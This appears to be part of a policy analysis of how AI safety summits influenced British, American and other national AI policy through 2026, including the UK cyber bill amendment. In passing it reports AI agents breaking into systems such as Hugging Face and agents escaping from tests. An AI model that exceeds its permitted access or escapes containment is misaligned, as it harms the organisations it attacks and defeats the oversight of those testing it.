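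UK ministers had promised an AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that observers expected one after Labour won the 2024 election, and that peers later complained when it didn't appear. By September 2026 the most ambitious proposal in parliament was a bill to ban superintelligent AI, from backbench MP Alex Sobel, who had no government support.

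The government's position then changed over about four months. The dates in the table come from ITPro, Narayan (2026), Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, and 10 Downing Street.

| Date in 2026 | What had just happened | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their agents | The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would look at compulsory testing if it became necessary |
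| 23 September | Several technology leaders had called for slower development | Narayan told MPs that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration |
| 12 October | The world had learned of the Medicare portal breach | Narayan said the government was exploring changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| 19 October | No new incident of the same kind | The government tabled an amendment on AI incidents |
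| 30 November | A cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions | The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair |

The cyber bill is older than all these events. The government designed it to update 2018 security rules for services such as hospitals and water companies. That made it a convenient place to add AI provisions quickly.

#### What the amendment does

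Descriptions of the new clause differ considerably. Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. For instance, an energy company's AI supplier could fall within the bill as a critical supplier. Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, says in *Cyber security* that the clause is too narrow. He says it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

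Both could be right, because a power can cover every developer in the world but apply only after something has gone wrong. Its reach will depend on regulations that the government still has to draft and discuss with industry.

In October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that ministers had offered no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. She was too pessimistic about the timetable, since the amendment came a week later. But her suspicion that any reporting duty would fall on the organisations that agents attack, and not on the AI companies, still looks fair. According to Miller, the bill requires operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours but leaves reports of near misses voluntary.

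The British bill might not cover an incident like the Medicare breach. The victim was a government agency, and the British government has so far promised only to review whether the bill should cover its own services. The developer would have no clear duty to report the incident either, so British law would offer little more than Australia had in June.

#### Why the position changed

Most accounts attribute the policy changes to the incidents rather than to the forums. Miller writes that the break-in at Hugging Face is widely seen as the reason the House of Lords added AI agents to the bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* also cites the break-in as background to three amendments by Lord Tarassenko, who wanted to give AISI statutory powers. Narayan warned that an attack like Australia's was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain.

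Burnham's own change came even later. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times judgement that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office in July. Another commentator thought he became interested only because of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from AISI. Burnham says the attackers used AI tools, although investigators hadn't identified them.

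"Loss of control" is a standard term in the Safety Report, but people who study AI risk used it long before Bletchley, so the wording is weak evidence that the forums influenced policy. A November report by the committee of MPs that oversees business policy, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), matches the forum texts much more closely. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including missing thresholds, no guaranteed access to models and no mandatory incident reporting. Several of these measures have appeared in forum texts since Seoul. But the MPs also cite agents escaping from tests, so they could have drawn up the same list from the summer's news. They propose an AI Safety and Security Bill and a separate regulator, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* sets out,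 but the proposal is not yet government policy.

AISI's letter is some evidence that the forums influenced national policy. Burnham asked the institute to publish the warning it had given him, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Without the institute, he would have learned about the cyberattack but might not have had trusted officials who could explain the wider danger. The Bletchley summit helped raise AISI's status, so the summit may have influenced Burnham three years later. But Britain had its taskforce before the summit, and the taskforce could have become an adviser without it.

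The forums had a weak direct effect on the October amendment, and incidents explain its timing much better. A weak to moderate indirect effect through AISI is plausible.

### The United States as a supplier

American federal policy moved away from the forums' early priorities after Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. His administration cancelled plans for the American institute's staff to attend the Paris summit and refused to sign the summit's declaration.

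The companies and many of the officials were the same after the election as before it. If attending forums had committed the US government to a policy, the government should have kept to that policy more closely after the election than it did.

A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the administration may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules, since the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. At the same summit the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated that the United States totally rejected "global governance of AI". He spent much of his speech promoting American chips and models to countries that want more control over their own AI. The endorsement was therefore consistent with existing US policy, and there is no sign that it required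 any domestic change.

National influence on the forums is much easier to show. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the institute to write guidelines for testing AI systems. The institute published its draft in January 2026, and the Network published similar points of agreement two weeks later. NIST wrote that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

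The order of events, the shared structure and the American account are consistent with one another. The Network's July guide follows the draft's order and refers readers to it for details, which a common source wouldn't explain. A common source could explain some of the similarities, since keeping practice questions separate from final ones was standard in machine learning long before NIST wrote about it.

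This could happen again with agents. Brookings reports that the American institute has an initiative on standards for agents, and the Network's next guidance is likely to cover them. The institute could then influence how nine other governments' testers work on a small budget. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

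The incidents of 2026 also affected Washington. In August, White House officials met with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss security tests, which ITPro expected to remain voluntary. The meeting followed an executive order on national security, and no forum seems to have prompted it, although the subject was close to the forums' concerns.

The forums had no detectable effect on American federal law and seem to have had only a weak effect on American testing practice. The United States, however, strongly influenced the Network's technical guidance.

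### Are institutions easier to change than laws?

The differences between the cases follow a fairly regular pattern. The table shows the forums' effect on whether a policy exists separately from their effect on what it contains.

| Case | Effect on existence | Effect on content | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later AI safety institutes | Moderate | Strong | Worry about AI after ChatGPT, with a British model to copy |
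| EU Code of Practice | Weak | Moderate | The AI Act |
| SB 53 | Weak | Moderate | State legislators and existing company practice |
| RAISE Act | Weak | Weak | State legislators and California's example |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Weak | Weak, except on the institute | Industrial policy |
| Britain's October amendment | Weak | Weak | Incidents with AI agents |
| US federal policy | None found | Weak | The change of president |

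Forums seem to affect institutions and technical practice more than they affect binding law. One reason is that institutes and technical advice are easier to adopt. A minister can create a small institute with a budget of a few million and hardly anyone will object, while a law needs a parliamentary majority and gives companies and foreign governments something to oppose. Technical advice is easier still, because practices such as reporting confidence intervals don't lose anyone money.

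This pattern doesn't prove that forums are particularly good at changing institutions. Anything that puts pressure on a government, including a scandal or a newspaper campaign, will probably produce a new office before it produces a new law. A fair test would be whether institutes spread faster among forum members than ideas that were equally easy to adopt but that no forum promoted. The institutes' common name and joint testing are better evidence of forum influence than their number.

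Laws also take longer. South Korea took almost two years to get from the subcommittee's vote to the final act, and the EU took about three from the Commission's proposal. Bletchley was only three years ago, so some of its effects on legislation may not have appeared yet, which is a reason to treat the weak grades as provisional.

### Do incidents, trade and politics explain more?

Incidents explain the timing of recent decisions far better than forums do. Britain proposed no law on frontier AI for almost three years after Bletchley, then introduced an amendment about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Australia signed forum declarations from 2023 onwards but still dropped mandatory guardrails. It accepted mandatory incident reporting less than seven weeks after the public learned of the Medicare breach. The incidents were new, whereas both countries had been in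 steady contact with the forums for years.

Incidents can also make a forum look more influential than it was. Australia announced its decision on 10 November, the day after governments and companies signed the Paris Call. The Australian government was responding to a review it had already received, although the dates alone could suggest that the Paris Call prompted the decision. The same break-ins had led to both the declaration and the law reform.

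But an incident doesn't determine how a government responds. Australia plans a reporting duty and a new regulator, Britain wants to collect information about incidents, and the White House talked to companies about voluntary tests. How far each would go seems to have depended on its politics. Australia's government had itself been breached and could present regulation as a defence of its citizens. Britain feared losing access to American models, while Trump had made winning the AI race a priority.

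Trade can slow regulation as well as spread it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction and worries that the new clause would make it worse. The British figure might make ministers cautious, but Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so other laws or ordinary business decisions must have caused those delays. The four-point difference between the UK and the EU is a better guide to how stricter AI rules might affect releases, though it also includes the effects of every other European law.

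The strongest argument for the forums is that they prepare ideas before a crisis creates demand for them. A government that wants to act within seven weeks has no time to invent a reporting system, train testers or find out what other countries require. It will use what already exists, and the forums helped create institutes, frameworks and a common vocabulary. On this view, the forums deserve some of the credit for Britain's change, even if incidents prompted it.

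The strongest argument against the forums' influence is that most of those ideas were available anyway. California's first frontier bill came before the Seoul summit, the EU's duties came before the company pledges, and three developers had written frameworks before they were asked to at any summit. Officials can read all of this online. Britain had the longest exposure to the forums and the best-funded institute, but it still did not require developers to report incidents when its prime minister called the moment a "tipping point".

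The second argument is more convincing about laws, because every important text has an older or closer source than a summit. The first is more convincing about institutions, because an official in Canberra or Seoul can read a safety framework online but needs working relationships to consult colleagues who have tested the same model. The best test of whether this preparation affects law will be the detailed rules Australia and Britain still have to write. If their definition of a serious incident comes from work their institutes did together, the forums will have had a moderate effect on legislation that incidents made possible.
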